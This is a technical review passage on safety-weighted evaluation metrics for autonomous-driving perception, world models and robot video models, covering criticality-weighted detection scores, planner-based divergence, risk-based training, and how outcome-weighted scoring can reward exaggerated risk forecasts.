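This gives 0.99 at one second, 0.5 at 2.5 seconds and 0.01 at four seconds. Similar formulas cover near misses and vehicles behind the car, and $C$ is the highest result. Pedestrians can change direction suddenly, so any pedestrian within about 5 or 6 metres gets a criticality of 1. The severity comes from accident statistics, based on the impact speed and, for pedestrians, their age.

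The score for a frame is

$$S_{\text{obj}} = 1 - \frac{16w_0 + 4w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n}{16c_0 + 4c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n},$$

where $c_i$ is the criticality of each object. For the formula to work as described, $w_i$ must be the weight $W$ for a missed object and 0 for a detected one, with the worst miss first. The multipliers 16 and 4 keep a serious miss from getting lost among many good detections.

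Suppose a detector finds nine of ten road users but misses a pedestrian with a criticality of 1 and a severity of 0.75. If the other nine have a criticality of 0.1, the score is 0.30, compared with 0.61 without the multipliers. If the other nine also have a criticality of 1, the same miss gives a score of 0.57. The pedestrian is in just as much danger in both cases, so averaging partly hides the danger even when the score is weighted.

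In an example from the EPSM study, a car approaches a junction and fails to detect a vehicle coming from the left. Over 28 frames, the safety score falls from 0.74 to 0.04 as the vehicle gets closer, while the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93. Gamerdinger and colleagues also tested 159 accident scenarios, in which the average F1 score was 0.97 and the average safety score was 0.70. They used simulated detectors with adjustable error rates, so the study shows that the safety score responds to dangerous misses, but it doesn't measure how often real detectors make them. They note that the two kinds of score agree in most scenarios.

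A detector can also find an object but put it in the wrong place. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, use a metric called USC (Uncompromising Spatial Constraints) that tolerates mistakes on the cautious side. It checks whether the predicted box $P$ covers the true box $G$ as seen from the car, and whether it is too far away:

$$\mathrm{USC} = \frac{\mathrm{area}(P \cap G)}{\mathrm{area}(G)} \times \left(\prod_{i=1}^{3} \min\left(1, \frac{d_i^G}{d_i^P}\right)\right)^{1/3}.$$

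The distances $d_i$ are measured from the car to the box's nearest point and to its left and right visible corners. The 2026 paper prints a maximum instead of the minimum, which must be a mistake, because a box that was too far away would then not be penalized. *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) gives the minimum in an earlier version of the metric.

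Suppose all three points are 10 metres away and the predicted box covers the object completely. A box placed at 9 metres scores 1, and a box at 11 metres scores 0.91. The ordinary distance error is one metre in both cases, but only the second box could make the car brake too late.

USC applies only to matched boxes, so Liao and colleagues average it with the nuScenes Detection Score to include misses and false detections. Two of the detectors they compared, PGD and BEVFusion, did well on standard scores but less well on USC. In earlier simulations, the combined score tracked collision rates more closely than standard detection scores did.

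A related score, EC-IoU, gives more weight to the parts of an object closest to the car. In a system using only laser scanners, adding roadside sensors to the car's own raised average precision from 57.0 to 67.5, but only from 55.1 to 55.8 when detections were judged correct by EC-IoU. Liao and colleagues suggest that the combined system tends to place vehicles slightly too far from the car. With both cameras and laser scanners, most of the gain remained under EC-IoU.

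The same weighting can help in training. Liao and colleagues added EC-IoU to the training loss of SparseDrive, a system that plans a path from camera images. The collision rate of its planned paths on nuScenes recordings fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, averaged over ten training runs. Its nuScenes Detection Score also dropped, from 52.4 to 51.5, so a developer choosing by that score would have rejected the version with the lower collision rate.

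The 2022 paper points out that a detector would count as safe under USC if it put every box directly in front of the car, even though the car could then never move. USC also ignores speed, so a car driving away counts as much as one approaching. More generally, geometry alone isn't enough to tell whether a mistake would change the car's behaviour. If the car is already stopping at a red light, failing to detect a pedestrian on the crossing may make no difference.

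### The change in a planner's output

A more direct test is to run the planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and compare the plans. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) does this with planning KL-divergence (PKL), which is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

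They start with the future positions of everyone on the road and ask how the probabilities would change if one car's perception were faulty. To make this calculable, they assume that nobody gets new information during the next few seconds. Road users then can't react to each other, so the joint probability is a product with one factor for each of them. The factors for the other road users are the same with perfect and faulty perception, and they cancel. Treating each moment as independent as well turns what remains into a sum over time:

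$$\mathrm{PKL} = \sum_{\Delta} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p(x_{t+\Delta} \mid o^*)\,\|\,p(x_{t+\Delta} \mid \hat o)\right).$$

Here $x_{t+\Delta}$ is the car's position $\Delta$ seconds from now, $o^*$ is the set of true objects and $\hat o$ is the set of detected ones. The probabilities come from a neural network trained to predict where human drivers go. It takes a map with the objects from the past two seconds and outputs a probability for each 30-centimetre square around the car. A perfect detector has a PKL of 0.

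Suppose a pedestrian is crossing, and the planner gives a 90% chance of stopping and a 10% chance of driving on. If the detector misses the pedestrian, these chances are reversed. The divergence at that moment is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.9} \approx 1.76.$$

If the detector instead misses a parked car behind the vehicle, and the chance of stopping falls only from 90% to 89%, the divergence is about 0.0005. This calculation needs no hand-written rule about distance or direction.

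Philion and colleagues confirmed that missed vehicles raise PKL more when they are close or fast, while the nuScenes Detection Score stays roughly the same. They also looked for the moment when MEGVII, then a leading detector, had its worst PKL. MEGVII had placed a false object right in front of the car, which made a truck ahead appear to be moving backwards.

To test whether PKL matches human judgement, Philion and colleagues added artificial errors to detections and showed online workers two versions of the same scene. They chose pairs where PKL and the nuScenes Detection Score ranked different versions as more dangerous. Across 75 scenes and 730 responses, the workers' judgements matched PKL's ranking 79% of the time. This is good evidence that PKL is closer to human judgement where the two scores conflict, but the 79% figure isn't an accuracy rate for ordinary scenes. Some comments suggested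 that workers had misunderstood the task, and no collision data confirmed their choices.

PKL measures how much a plan changes, not how much more dangerous it becomes. In the example above, suppose the road is clear but the detector reports a pedestrian who isn't there, and the chance of stopping rises from 10% to 90%. The divergence is again 1.76. Needless braking can cause a crash, but it is usually less harmful than driving into someone. Because PKL assumes that other road users don't react, it also can't show whether the driver behind would stop in time.

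PKL is also limited by its planner. On recordings not used in training, the planner's most likely square was correct only 19% of the time, and its average error was 1.27 metres. If a planner has never learned to slow down for dogs, missing a dog doesn't worsen the PKL score. In one scene with a very good PKL, the detector falsely detected several pedestrians while the car was waiting at a traffic light. Philion and colleagues accept that this could matter when a taxi needs to locate its passenger, and they don't recommend using PKL alone.

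A planner trained to copy ordinary driving may need less information than a safe one. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that two situations can be equivalent for predicting reward yet differ in a variable needed to choose a safe action. A metric based on the imitating planner's output would give that variable no weight. This may partly explain why planner-based scores tracked collisions less well than average precision did in the CARLA tests.

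### The expected harm of an error

*Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (Corso, Katz and colleagues, 2022) goes further by tracing an error through the controller to its consequences. The controller acts on a perceived state $s + \epsilon$, where $s$ is the true state and $\epsilon$ is the error, but the outcome depends on $s$.

They first assume how likely different errors are in each state. For every combination of state and error, they find the action the controller would take and the probabilities of the states that would follow. Working backwards from the end gives the distribution of total future cost $Z(s, \epsilon)$ if the system makes error $\epsilon$ now and typical errors later. The risk function summarizes this distribution in one number:

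$$\rho_\alpha(s, \epsilon) = \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\left[Z(s, \epsilon)\right].$$

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average harm in the worst $1 - \alpha$ share of outcomes. Suppose that of 100 equally likely futures, 95 cause no harm, four cause 10 units of harm and one causes 100. With $\alpha = 0$, CVaR is the ordinary average, 1.4. With $\alpha = 0.95$, it is the average of the worst five, 28, and with $\alpha = 0.99$ it is 100.

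Corso and colleagues illustrate the method with a pendulum that a controller has to keep upright using camera images. Suppose the pendulum is leaning by 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, and isn't moving. If the error is +0.2, the estimated lean is 0.4 and the controller pushes the pendulum back towards upright. If the error is −0.2, the estimated lean is zero and the controller does nothing, so the pendulum falls. The squared error is 0.04 in both cases, but the risk is higher in the second.

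To make use of this difference, the researchers added the risk to the ordinary training loss $L$. If $\hat s$ is the perceived state, the new loss is

$$L_R = L(s, \hat s) + \lambda\,\rho_\alpha(s, \hat s - s),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the importance of risk. The perception network still makes mistakes, but training pushes them in the safer direction. Mean time to failure rose from 234 steps to 492, out of a maximum of 500. The 492 comes from the best of five values of $\alpha$. Three others gave between 473 and 489, so the improvement didn't depend on a lucky choice, but performance fell to 391 when the calculation became too pessimistic. If every future goes as badly as possible, the pendulum falls whatever the network perceives, and training has no reason to prefer one error over another.

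The risk function can also show which training data to collect. Corso and colleagues weight each state by

$$w_\alpha(s) = \max_\epsilon \rho_\alpha(s, \epsilon) - \rho_\alpha(s, 0),$$

the risk with the worst error minus the risk with no error. This favours states where perception makes a difference. A state in which disaster is certain has a high risk, but its weight is zero because perfect perception wouldn't help.

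The same reasoning applies to a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour that needs 14 metres to brake. The table uses invented risks, with a penalty of 100 for hitting a pedestrian.

| Distance to pedestrian | Risk if detected now | Risk if missed now | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 metres | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 20 metres | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| 80 metres | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At 20 metres, the car has less than half a second to start braking, while at 80 metres it will have many more chances to detect the pedestrian. EPSM would give nearly full criticality to the pedestrian at 5 metres, where detection comes too late to prevent a collision. The table gives that pedestrian a weight of zero, but only because it counts every collision equally. Braking over the last 5 metres would reduce the impact speed from 50 to about 40 kilometres an hour, so the weight would be above zero if faster collisions counted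 as worse.

On the pendulum, choosing training data this way worked very well when data were scarce. With 50 examples, mean time to failure was 152 steps for evenly spread data and 273 to 500 steps for weighted data, depending on $\alpha$.

The researchers then tested both methods on a more realistic problem, a camera system that detects other aircraft so that a controller can avoid them. They simulated 1,000 encounters, each of which would end in a near mid-air collision (passing within 50 metres vertically and 100 metres horizontally) if neither aircraft changed course. The new loss alone helped slightly, the weighted data cut near collisions by 33%, and the two together cut them by 37%.

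The improvement barely showed in an ordinary test on images with aircraft spread evenly across the camera's view, where recall rose only from 0.38 to 0.39 and precision from 0.78 to 0.79. But the new system found aircraft more often when there was just enough time to avoid them. These results come from three training runs per method and simple encounters, in which aircraft approached nearly head-on in straight lines.

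Expected harm is the best of the four bases in principle, but the calculation is hard to extend from a pendulum to a street. Corso and colleagues divided each main variable for the pendulum into 41 values. At that resolution, a pedestrian's position and velocity on the ground, which take four variables, would give about 2.8 million combinations. Two pedestrians would give about 8 trillion. Approximate methods could reduce the computation, but they would add their own errors. The calculation also assumes that each error depends only on the current state, so it doesn't cover perception systems that combine information over time. With a world model, it would also have to cover errors in the predictions for every plan the planner considers.

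Grading the outcomes of a limited number of plans takes less computation than calculating the risk of every state. *DA-WAM* (2026) trains a driving model on paths that are close to an expert's but have worse safety outcomes, such as a path that passes a metre nearer to a pedestrian. Later in training, errors on unsafe paths get larger weights, and the model also learns to rank safe paths above unsafe ones. However, this method can only teach the model about dangers that the grading detects.

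### Who chooses the weights?

Setting the weights requires someone to judge how bad each consequence is, even if a simulation predicts every consequence perfectly. In Volk and colleagues' metric, a likely death reduces the collision factor by 1 and a collision with almost no effect reduces it by 0.1. If a developer averages this factor over frames, ten of the mildest collisions count as much as one likely death. The researchers chose the intermediate scores by dividing the scale into equal steps, so the ten-to-one ratio isn't based on evidence.

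Weights based on accident statistics still depend on such choices. With speed in kilometres per hour, EPSM's formulas give a 30-year-old pedestrian hit at 50 a 3% chance of dying and an 80-year-old a 29% chance. EPSM converts these risks into severities of 0.60 and 0.74, so the older pedestrian is about ten times as likely to die, but the severity is less than a quarter higher. Someone could reasonably argue for a larger difference, or for ignoring age. Liao and colleagues argued in 2022 that no type of object should count more than another, because a car should avoid hitting all of them.

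The weights could also depend on exposure, meaning how often a situation occurs. The data weighting used by Corso and colleagues does not include exposure, so a state that occurs on every flight can have the same weight as one that occurs once in a million flights. That may be right for training, where rare dangers need more examples. A metric meant to estimate total harm should multiply by exposure, but the result would then depend on where the data came from. For example, if a car were tested mostly on motorways, failing to detect children near schools would barely affect its score.

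How much weight to give rare extremes is also a value judgement. Suppose one system has the 100 futures described earlier, with an average cost of 1.4, and another has a cost of 2 in every future. The first is better on average, but its CVaR at $\alpha = 0.95$ is 28, compared with 2 for the second. The multipliers of 16 and 4 in EPSM reflect one such judgement, and the use of the worst miss in each frame by Volk and colleagues reflects another. Researchers usually pick these numbers while designing a metric, although pedestrians bear much of the risk. Developers should at least publish the numbers and explain why they chose them.

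Researchers should also report the parts of a score along with the total. EPSM combines object detection and lane detection scores, giving more weight to the worse one. If one is 0 and the other is 1, the combined score is 0.13 before final adjustments, while a plain average would give 0.5. This is a sensible precaution, but a reader who sees only 0.13 can't tell whether the car missed a pedestrian or a lane marking.

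An overall score can rise even when a model gets worse at safety-critical prediction. In *Answer Correction with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), further training of a model that answers questions about driving scenes raised the number of correct answers about normal perception and prediction from 459 to 500. Correct answers about safety-critical prediction, such as whether a pedestrian is about to cross, fell from 542 to 530, but the overall score still rose. The fall of 12 in about 660 questions could be partly chance. The training reward counted every correct answer equally, so gains on normal questions could offset losses on safety-critical ones. These two categories together would still show an improvement if each safety-critical answer counted three times as much as a normal one, but a decline if it counted four times as much.

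## What goes wrong when only dangerous cases are scored?

Scoring a model only on cases that ended in harm rewards it for predicting harm everywhere. Giving those cases extra weight has the same effect to a lesser degree. Developers can avoid both problems by choosing or weighting cases according to what was known before the outcome. Counting harmful events, by contrast, can make a model or robot look safe when it does very little.

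### The forecaster's dilemma

If nobody checks the forecasts for quiet days, a forecaster does best by always predicting disaster. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) named this first problem, which arises because people tend to judge forecasters after a catastrophe. In 2012, for example, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for not warning the public of an earthquake that killed 309 people, though the country's supreme court later acquitted the scientists.

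Lerch and colleagues demonstrated this with 10,000 simulated outcomes from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best possible forecast used all the information available before each outcome. The "extremist" forecast used the same information but added 2.5 to every prediction.

| Forecast | Mean squared error, all outcomes | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
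| Best possible | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always the average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist's error was ten times the best possible over all outcomes, but it was the lowest of the three forecasters' errors on the extreme outcomes. Extreme outcomes are partly due to bad luck, so even a perfect forecaster usually predicts something milder.

The same thing happened with real economic forecasts. When Lerch and colleagues scored four models only on quarters with high inflation, all four seemed worse at predicting the current quarter than a quarter one year ahead.

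The dilemma matters most when outcomes are hard to predict. In the simulation, the best forecast got the best score even on extreme outcomes once the available information was good enough. The dilemma should therefore affect a test that starts half a second before a crash less than one that starts three seconds before.

### How outcome weights inflate risk

A proper scoring rule gives an honest forecast the best expected score. Squared error is one example. If the true risk of harm is $q$ and a model reports $p$, the expected squared error is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$, which is smallest at $p = q$.

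Now give each case a weight of $w_1$ if harm occurred and $w_0$ if it didn't. The expected score becomes

$$q\,w_1(1-p)^2 + (1-q)\,w_0\,p^2 .$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $p$ to zero gives

$$p = \frac{q\,w_1}{q\,w_1 + (1-q)\,w_0}.$$

With a true risk of 1% and weights of 100 for harmful cases and 1 for harmless ones, the best-scoring report is $1/(1 + 0.99)$, or about 50%. In the forecaster's dilemma, $w_0$ is zero, so only harmful cases count and the best-scoring report is 100% for any risk above zero.

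Other proper scores behave the same way. Multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes the best forecast proportional to the true probability times that weight. A video model trained this way could show an accident in half of its sampled futures when the real chance is 1%.

The weights multiply the odds of harm by $w_1/w_0$, so a developer who knows them can undo the effect. The danger is counting the severity of an error twice. Suppose hitting a pedestrian is 100 times as bad as braking unnecessarily. A planner given accurate risk estimates should then brake when the risk exceeds about 1%. If the model's estimates already include the 100-to-1 weights and the planner still brakes at 1%, it will brake at a true risk of about 0.01%.

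Outcome weights can also make a model learn less. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, weighting each case of pneumonia 99 times as heavily as other cases. They also trained the network without weights and adjusted its predictions afterwards. The unweighted network did better even on the weighted score, at every stage of training in all five runs. They attribute this to the weights pushing uncertain predictions towards pneumonia, so that telling those cases apart improves the network's score less.

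The same pattern appeared in a second image-classification task, but it doesn't always hold. The ball-region loss in Pong is also an outcome weight, yet it improved most of the world models, perhaps because learning about the ball at all helped them more than the distortion hurt.

### Choosing cases before the outcome

A weight that depends only on what was known before the outcome doesn't inflate risk. If the weight is $w$ whether or not harm follows, the expected score is

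$$w\left[q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2\right],$$

which is still smallest at $p = q$. A developer could count scenes with a pedestrian at the kerb 100 times as much as empty roads, and the honest risk would remain the best report in every scene. The weight only makes it more costly for a model with limited capacity to neglect the pedestrians.

For the same reason, a test can use every clip that starts with a pedestrian near the kerb, but using only clips in which the car hits a pedestrian creates the forecaster's dilemma. Choosing training clips by their endings also weights training by outcome. The neutral world model was trained on far more crashes than occur in ordinary driving, which could make it overestimate the risk in ambiguous scenes. Its false collision rate therefore matters as much as its collision recall.

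Choosing cases by what the models predict is also risky. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, imagines a weather agency comparing two rainfall systems, A and B, on heavy rain only. If the agency scores every hour in which either system forecasts at least 20 mm, B's developers can sometimes have it forecast exactly 20 mm to bring a favourable hour into the test. If the agency selects hours by A's forecasts alone, B can't influence the selection, but A's developers can avoid the comparison by keeping every forecast just below 20 mm. It is safer to choose cases by something neither system controls, such as the recorded scene at the start of a clip.

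### Masks drawn from the future

A mask drawn around a pedestrian in the true future frame is an outcome weight, because when the model makes its prediction, it doesn't know where the pedestrian will be. The formula above therefore applies to the ball-region loss. With the 46-to-1 weight from the street example, a pedestrian with only a 5% chance of stepping out would appear at 71% of full contrast instead of 5%.

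If the score ignores everything outside the mask, $w_0$ is zero, and the best prediction shows a solid pedestrian everywhere one might reach. If this score were used as a test, a model that fills the road with identical pedestrians would get full marks.

A mask based on the last observed frame avoids this, but it may cover the place the pedestrian has just left. It is better to cover everywhere the pedestrian could go. Someone walking at 1.5 metres per second can move three metres in two seconds, so the mask would cover the ground within three metres of where they were last seen. This mask depends only on the present, so it doesn't reward the model for exaggerating.

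The box-guided loss avoids the problem in another way. It adds weight only where the model's input includes boxes showing where the road users will be. The extra weight encourages the model to draw them well without making it treat them as more likely to be there, but it does little to teach the model to predict their positions.

### Splitting a score at the danger line

Taggart shows how to emphasise extremes without rewarding exaggerated forecasts. The method splits squared error into an ordinary part and an extreme part, and an honest forecast of the mean still has the best expected score on each part.

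Suppose a model predicts that a pedestrian will be $x$ metres from the car in two seconds, the true distance turns out to be $y$, and any distance below $t = 10$ metres is dangerous. The dangerous part of the squared error is

$$(t-y)_+^2 - (t-x)_+^2 - 2(x-y)(t-x)_+ ,$$

where $(z)_+$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. If both distances are above 10 metres, this is zero. If both are below, it is the whole squared error. Every case stays in the test, so false alarms count as well as misses.

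Taggart compared two artificial forecasting systems on 10,000 cases, treating values above 10 as extreme.

| Part of the squared error | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | 0.61 | 2.65 |
| Above 10 | 3.53 | 1.36 |
| Total | 4.14 | 4.02 |

The difference in the totals could be due to chance, but the differences in both parts are far too large to be explained that way. If high values are the dangerous ones, B is clearly the better system.

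This score can penalise a false alarm more than a miss, which is awkward for safety. If the pedestrian is at 8 metres and the model predicts 12, the squared error is 16 and the dangerous part of it is 4. If the pedestrian is at 12 metres and the model predicts 8, the squared error is still 16, but the dangerous part is 12, three times as large.

A thought experiment with many planners shows why. Each planner brakes if the predicted distance is below its own limit. Squared error adds up a penalty for every planner whose limit lies between the predicted and true distances, and the penalty grows with the gap between the limit and the true distance. The dangerous part includes only limits below 10 metres. The affected limits are within 2 metres of the true distance in the miss, but 2 to 4 metres from it in the false alarm.

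The scoring method can change which weather model ranks best. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared HRES, a leading physics-based model, with three AI models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind in 2022. HRES generally did best when they scored only the records that occurred. Under the threshold-weighted error, which uses the same split as Taggart, HRES did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer lead times.

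HRES predicted 52% more heat records than occurred, while Aurora, one of the AI models, predicted 62% fewer. HRES missed fewer of the observed records (47%, compared with 73% for Aurora), but a larger share of the records it predicted were false alarms (65%, compared with 29%). Scoring only observed records hides these false alarms, while the threshold-weighted error penalizes them heavily. Biegert and colleagues found that the models contained similar amounts of information about extremes and differed mainly in how often they predicted them. Neither ranking therefore shows which model would be more useful for issuing warnings.

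If misses are worse than false alarms, a developer can ask for a cautious forecast instead of the mean, such as the distance with only a 5% chance that the pedestrian is closer. The standard score for this forecast gives a penalty of 0.95 per metre when the pedestrian is closer than predicted and 0.05 per metre when they are further away. The penalty per metre is therefore 19 times as large for misses, but reporting the 5% distance honestly still gives the best expected score. Taggart's method can split this score too.

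For a world model that samples many futures, a threshold-weighted score can use all of them. Let $F(z)$ be the share of sampled futures in which the pedestrian is within $z$ metres, and let $\mathbb{1}\{y \le z\}$ be 1 if the pedestrian really was within that distance and 0 otherwise. The score is

$$\int_0^{10}\left(F(z) - \mathbb{1}\{y \le z\}\right)^2 dz .$$

This is the threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score, limited here to dangerous distances. It is proper, so showing too many or too few close encounters does not improve the model's score on average. But it ignores how the model distributes probability among pedestrian distances above 10 metres. For that reason, *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) combines weighted and ordinary scores for training.

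### Too few dangerous cases

Threshold-weighted scores may not be much better than ordinary scores at identifying the better model. In the simulation with the extremist, this type of score restored the correct order, but the best possible forecast scored 0.018, close to the 0.019 for a forecast with no information about the individual case. In tests with 100 observations each, Lerch and colleagues found that weighted scores didn't consistently pick the better forecast more often than ordinary scores did.

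If no dangerous outcome occurs during the test, the model that gives danger the lower probability gets the better weighted score. Suppose one scene in 1,000 ends in a collision. A test of 1,000 scenes has a 37% chance of containing no collisions, and a model that never predicts them would then score best.

In *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, Holzmann and Klar (2017) reply that weighted scores help when only one region of outcomes matters and a forecast is good there but poor elsewhere. They simulated two forecasts that were equally wrong overall, but one was exactly right for high values. Ordinary scores picked that forecast no more often than chance, while weighted scores picked it much more often when the region was well chosen. They also proved that the censored likelihood score gives the most powerful test among weighted scores that depend only on the forecast inside the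 region. This score uses the full likelihood of outcomes inside the region and, for all other outcomes, only the total probability of falling outside it.

Similarly, two forecasting models did not differ significantly overall on 1,525 days of Deutsche Bank share prices, but one was significantly better at predicting large losses. Models A and B in the street example also have different strengths, since one is better at brickwork and the other at pedestrians, so a weighted score could help to choose between them if the test contains enough dangerous outcomes. Adding scenes that look risky at the start is a sound way to get more dangerous outcomes.

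### Looking safe by doing little

In *RoboPhys-3D* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), four video models generated robot videos for 50 simulated tasks. A network turned each video into commands, which a simulated robot carried out. In the table, collision safety measures how well the robot avoided unintended collisions. Task success is the sum of three measures, including how often the commands completed the task. Motion quality combines the amount of movement with its smoothness and steadiness.

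| Source of the video | Collision safety (out of 1) | Task success (out of 3) | Motion quality (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 0.939 | 2.43 | 2.58 |
| CogVideoX | 0.965 | 0.40 | 2.02 |
| Cosmos 3 | 0.946 | 2.09 | 2.87 |
| RoboDreamer | 0.893 | 0.15 | 2.70 |
| Wan 2.2 | 0.831 | 1.56 | 3.16 |

CogVideoX had the best collision safety score, better even than the original demonstrations, but its task success was only 16.5% of theirs. Wang and colleagues warn against reading the safety score alone, because CogVideoX's videos contain little motion and so offer few chances to collide. RoboDreamer had even lower task success but collided more, so failing at tasks doesn't guarantee a good safety score. Cosmos 3 did well on both measures.

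But looking only at task success can hide collisions. The benchmark's compact summary score includes only measures that closely track task success, and collision safety isn't one of them. Wan 2.2 has the worst collision safety of the four models but the second-best summary score.

In driving tests, weighting detections by nearness similarly favoured overly cautious driving that completed less of the route. World models can also look safe by predicting little change. A video that repeats the last frame never shows a new collision, so its false collision rate and its collision recall are both close to zero.

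For robots, one remedy is to count only tasks completed without a collision. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) calls this "safe-success" and reports it beside the collision rate and ordinary task success. A robot that stands still gets no credit under this measure. The collision rate is still necessary, because safe-success counts a harmless failure the same as one in which the robot hits somebody.

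*Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* (2026) also counts runs that reach the goal without touching an obstacle, but its main safety measure divides that count by the number of successful runs. A robot that reaches the goal in 2 runs out of 100, both without contact, scores 100%, while one that reaches it in 90 runs, 81 of them without contact, scores 90%. The benchmark records the robot's speed at first contact, which helps distinguish a light touch from a hard impact.

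## How can a safety-weighted metric be checked before it is trusted?

Developers can test a safety-weighted metric by adding known errors to predictions and checking that more dangerous errors get worse scores. They also need to compare the scores with the harm that occurs when a system acts on the predictions. Adding errors is easy, but measuring harm takes many trials because serious harm is rare.

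### Planting known faults

Suppose a developer edits a real frame from the street example in three ways and scores each edited frame against the original. The first edit deletes the pedestrian. The second moves a parked car one metre sideways without putting it in anyone's way. The third adds 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the brightness of an area of brickwork that covers 40% of the frame.

A good safety metric should penalize the missing pedestrian most and the brickwork least. The table assumes that the pedestrian and the car both differ from their background by 0.5, that the car is 32 pixels wide and 26 pixels high, and that a metre spans 18 pixels.

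| Edit | Mean squared error (MSE) | MSE + 0.1 × error over all road-user pixels | MSE + 0.1 × error averaged per road user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian deleted | 0.0005 | 0.0081 | 0.0130 |
| Car moved one metre | 0.0014 | 0.0112 | 0.0085 |
| Brickwork brightened | 0.0040 | 0.0040 | 0.0040 |

Plain MSE ranks the errors in exactly the reverse of the right order. Adding an error term for the road users' pixels, like the ball-region loss in Pong, ranks both road-user faults above the brickwork, but still penalizes the moved car more than the missing pedestrian because the car has more pixels. Averaging the error over each road user's pixels first gives the right order.

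In *RigidBench*, Jain and Wu (2026) tested new metrics for generated videos by planting faults and pairing each one with a less serious change of similar size. One metric, which compares the appearance of objects in small matching patches, rose 6.3 times as much when they swapped patches between objects as when they altered the brightness curve. Pixel error rose 1.3 times as much. When they moved objects up to half a metre along the camera's line of sight, the position error in the image stayed at zero, while the error in 3D position grew as it should. A driving metric needs to detect such shifts, because the distance ahead determines whether a car can stop in time.

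Deleting an object would expose a weakness in another *RigidBench* measurement, the distance between an object's centre in the two videos. This measurement skips frames where the object has vanished, so it doesn't penalise the deletion. The benchmark's measure of overlap between outlines does penalise it. One test in *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* is safer because it assigns the largest possible position error when a detector finds no road user in the generated frame.

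The planted faults should include small objects. *LoopNav* (2025), a benchmark of spatial consistency, tested its score by deleting objects, swapping their positions, changing colours and shifting the whole frame. A change of hue left the score at 1.000, as intended. But the deletion test removed the largest suitable object in each frame, and considered only objects that filled between 0.2% and 40% of the frame. The pedestrian in the street example fills 0.22%, so the test would rarely delete anyone that small.

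The faults used to test a metric should also vary in kind and severity. *Generative Action Tell-Tales* (2025) corrupted between 10% and 100% of the frames in videos of people moving. Its score for smooth motion got worse as the researchers shuffled or reversed more frames, but not as they replaced more frames with copies of the first one, because identical neighbouring frames count as perfectly smooth.

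*WeVisCut* (2026), a paper on automatic video editing, describes a protocol with five kinds of damage, each applied at three strengths and aimed at one of the paper's five metrics. Recording how every metric responds to every kind of damage shows whether a metric detects the fault it is meant to detect or reacts to any change.

A metric can also react to traces of the editing. If deleting a pedestrian leaves a smudge on the road, the score may fall because of the smudge rather than the missing pedestrian. A developer could add the same smudge to an empty road and check that the score barely changes. *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* (2026) moved objects within photographs and measured the visible seams around them. The results remained stable after removing the 5% or 10% of images with the worst seams.

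### Changing the action or the policy

A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres in one second at constant speed, and about 10.5 if it brakes hard. A world model should therefore predict that braking leaves the car about 3.5 metres farther from a pedestrian ahead. If the model predicts the same distance for both actions, a metric that rates it highly has missed a serious fault.

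In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) tested how three world models respond to actions, without making new recordings. They kept the real outcome fixed and gave the models the correct action, a zero action or a reversed one. The wrong actions raised the prediction error in all three, so the models did use the action. But colour changes also raised the error, although they didn't alter any movement in the scene. Comparing the effect of a wrong action with that of a harmless change in appearance is therefore a useful check.

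A model can also respond to actions in general but still predict success for actions that would fail, as Yang and colleagues found with the altered robot actions in MiraBench. The test should therefore include some actions that end in harm.

The model should also be tested with a policy it wasn't trained with, since the frozen-model test in Pong showed that the original agent's success can reveal little about the model. Suppose a cautious driving policy crashes in 1% of simulated trips and a reckless one in 10%, but the world model predicts 1% for both. A metric calculated only on scenes from the cautious policy would miss this error.

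### Comparing the score with closed-loop harm

More accurate predictions don't always lead to fewer collisions. *Jev with Foresight* (2026) tested a language-guided driving system in replayed traffic with two sources of predictions, a learned world model and an assumption that every vehicle would keep its present velocity. For vehicles that reacted to the car, the world model had a median error of 0.28 metres, compared with 1.19 metres for constant velocity. Yet the car collided in 2.8% of episodes when it used the world model and 1.8% when it assumed constant velocity.

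In 10 episodes, only the car using the world model collided, and in 5, only the car using the constant-velocity model did. If the two were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would occur about 30% of the time, so the result doesn't show that the world model was more dangerous. It does show that a large improvement in position error may bring no measurable reduction in collisions.

The study also measured errors in the situations the car itself reached. There, the world model missed 7.9% of dangerous actions and raised false alarms for 9.8% of safe ones, compared with 8.5% and 15.5% for constant velocity. These rates fit the collision results better than the position errors do, since they suggest the world model's main advantage was fewer false alarms.

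Developers can also plant a fault in the model itself and observe the harm. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) added noise to one variable that affected which goal a simulated agent pursued. Of 240 episodes, 197 succeeded, 35 ended in a hazard and 8 ran out of time. The total prediction error did not reflect these differences in outcome. A useful metric should distinguish this model from one with the same amount of noise in variables that don't affect decisions.

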